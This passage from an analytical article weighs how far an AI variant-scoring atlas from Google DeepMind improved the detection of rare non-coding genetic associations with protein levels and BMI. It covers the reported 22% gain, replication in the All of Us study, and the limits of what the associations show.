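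*PLA2G7* is a better example of refining a signal than of discovering one. If the threshold was close to the 8.71 × 10⁻⁹ used in the 2025 study, the JARVIS group had already passed it easily, and AVI's contribution was to make the list of variants to investigate much shorter. The researchers presumably picked this region because the contrast was striking, so it is unlikely to be typical.

### The 22% gain

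Across all the proteins, filtering with the Atlas raised the number of conditionally independent non-coding associations by 22%. Groups often overlap, so one functional variant can make a dozen of them significant. In the 2026 study, Hawkes and colleagues therefore identified independent associations step by step, keeping the strongest group, adjusting for it, and checking whether any other group still had an association of its own.

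Adding the Atlas groups to the conventional groups increased the number of independent associations by 22%. Neither Google DeepMind nor Switzerland Omics gives the counts behind this percentage. The gain is more impressive if the baseline included groups filtered by older scores such as JARVIS, but neither company says whether it did.

The older filters added less in the 2025 study. Of its 357 independent non-coding associations, 18 appeared only when Hawkes and colleagues selected highly conserved variants, and 16 only when they used JARVIS. Together, these added about 11% to the other 323. The comparison with the Atlas's 22% is rough because the two studies used different sets of proteins and different numbers of people.

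Switzerland Omics also reports that 241 associations remained after a further adjustment for individual rare and low-frequency variants already known to affect the proteins. Of these, 177 (73%) came from groups filtered with the Atlas. Researchers would probably have found many of the 177 without it. If the 22% gain applied to the 241, the Atlas would have added only about 43 associations. For most of the others, an Atlas group probably replaced a conventional group that had picked up the same signal less clearly, as happened with *PLA2G7*.

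The mix of tests that found associations supports this reading. With the Atlas filters, burden tests and SKAT produced a larger share of the associations and ACAT-V a smaller share. The Atlas team interprets this shift as a sign that its groups contain a higher proportion of functional variants, which fits the small example above.

The published accounts combine the groups filtered by AVI with those filtered by individual AlphaGenome predictions, so AVI could be responsible for most of the 22% gain or very little of it. AVI might have contributed more because it can use conservation, which AlphaGenome does not measure. But a filter based on predicted RNA from one gene is better matched to a study of that gene's protein, and it could separate variants that raise expression from those that lower it.

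Some of the gain could also come from strict filtering in general. Keeping the top 1% of variants by CADD, in the same regions and with the same number of extra tests, would show how much of the gain is specific to the Atlas.

### What a stronger association shows about AVI

If filtering by AVI strengthens associations more often than expected by chance, AVI must be keeping a larger share of the variants that matter. This evidence is useful because it comes from measured protein levels rather than clinical experts' judgements. It also covers non-coding DNA in living people, which the genome-editing screens mostly do not.

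AVI's training data overlap with the test data, because gnomAD includes many UK Biobank participants. This overlap is unlikely to explain the result, because the training labels record only whether a variant is rare, and all the variants in these groups are rare. The model could not have learned from the training data which of them change the amount of a particular protein. A more important limitation is that this was not an outside test, since Google DeepMind lists Hawkes among the contributors to the Atlas.

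The association does not establish what any one variant does. A group of four variants can have a highly significant association even if one of them is harmless, and with so few carriers it is hard to tell which one. Google DeepMind writes that the analysis let Hawkes "pinpoint specific regulatory variants", but for *PLA2G7* the published figures support an association only for the group as a whole.

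They do not confirm AlphaGenome's explanation either. The four variants might weaken the gene's promoter, or they might affect the protein in some other way. Switzerland Omics points out that AVI does not rely on AlphaGenome alone, so a successful AVI filter does not show that a particular molecular prediction is correct. Only laboratory tests of each variant could establish the mechanism.

Sometimes none of the variants in a group is responsible, and carriers may instead share a nearby variant that sequencing failed to detect. In 2025, Hawkes and colleagues found that the protein CD177 appeared to have 49 independent associations with individual variants. Sequencing had barely covered part of its gene, so it had most likely missed the causal variant, whose signal many neighbouring variants then picked up. They excluded 1,247 genes from later analyses because of poor coverage. An AVI filter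 cannot correct for a variant that is missing from the data.

### Body mass index

Hawkes also used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants linked to body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. These are harder to find than variants linked to blood protein levels. A variant that reduces a gene's expression can directly lower the amount of protein made from that gene, but BMI depends on a great many genes and on how people live, so any one variant is likely to have a small effect.

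Hawkes started with hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in the UK Biobank, kept the 1% that the Atlas predicts to have the most impact, and found 19 regions associated with BMI. Google DeepMind describes these regions as a guide for further research. Neither its announcement nor the University of Exeter's mentions whether the associations were replicated in a separate set of people, or how many of the 19 regions are new. The 2026 study had already found 25 non-coding groups associated with BMI without using the Atlas.

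Hawkes and colleagues tested whether their results replicated in All of Us, a large American health study, using data from 225,515 people.

| Groups of rare variants | Tested in All of Us | P below 0.05 | Passed the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (height, BMI and waist-hip ratio) | 118 | 91 (77%) | 45 (38%) |
| Non-coding (height and BMI) | 50 | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |

Chance alone would give two or three non-coding groups with a P value below 0.05. The three that passed the stricter threshold, including the one in *FGF18*, are probably real, but most of the others had no support.

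An association that fails to replicate may still be real. All of Us provided about half as many people as the UK Biobank, and a variant that is rare in Britain may be absent from an American sample. AVI could help because researchers in a second study can apply the same cut-off to the same region and pool whichever rare variants their own participants carry, even if these differ from the variants in the first study.

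Researchers could also check whether the 19 regions lie near common variants already linked to BMI. In the 2026 study, seven non-coding groups associated with height had some support among All of Us participants of European ancestry, and all seven were within 35,000 DNA letters of a common variant known to affect height. Only about 21% of the genome is that close to such a variant, so all seven are unlikely to be there by chance. A similar pattern for BMI would make the 19 regions more credible, but they would still need to be tested in new people.
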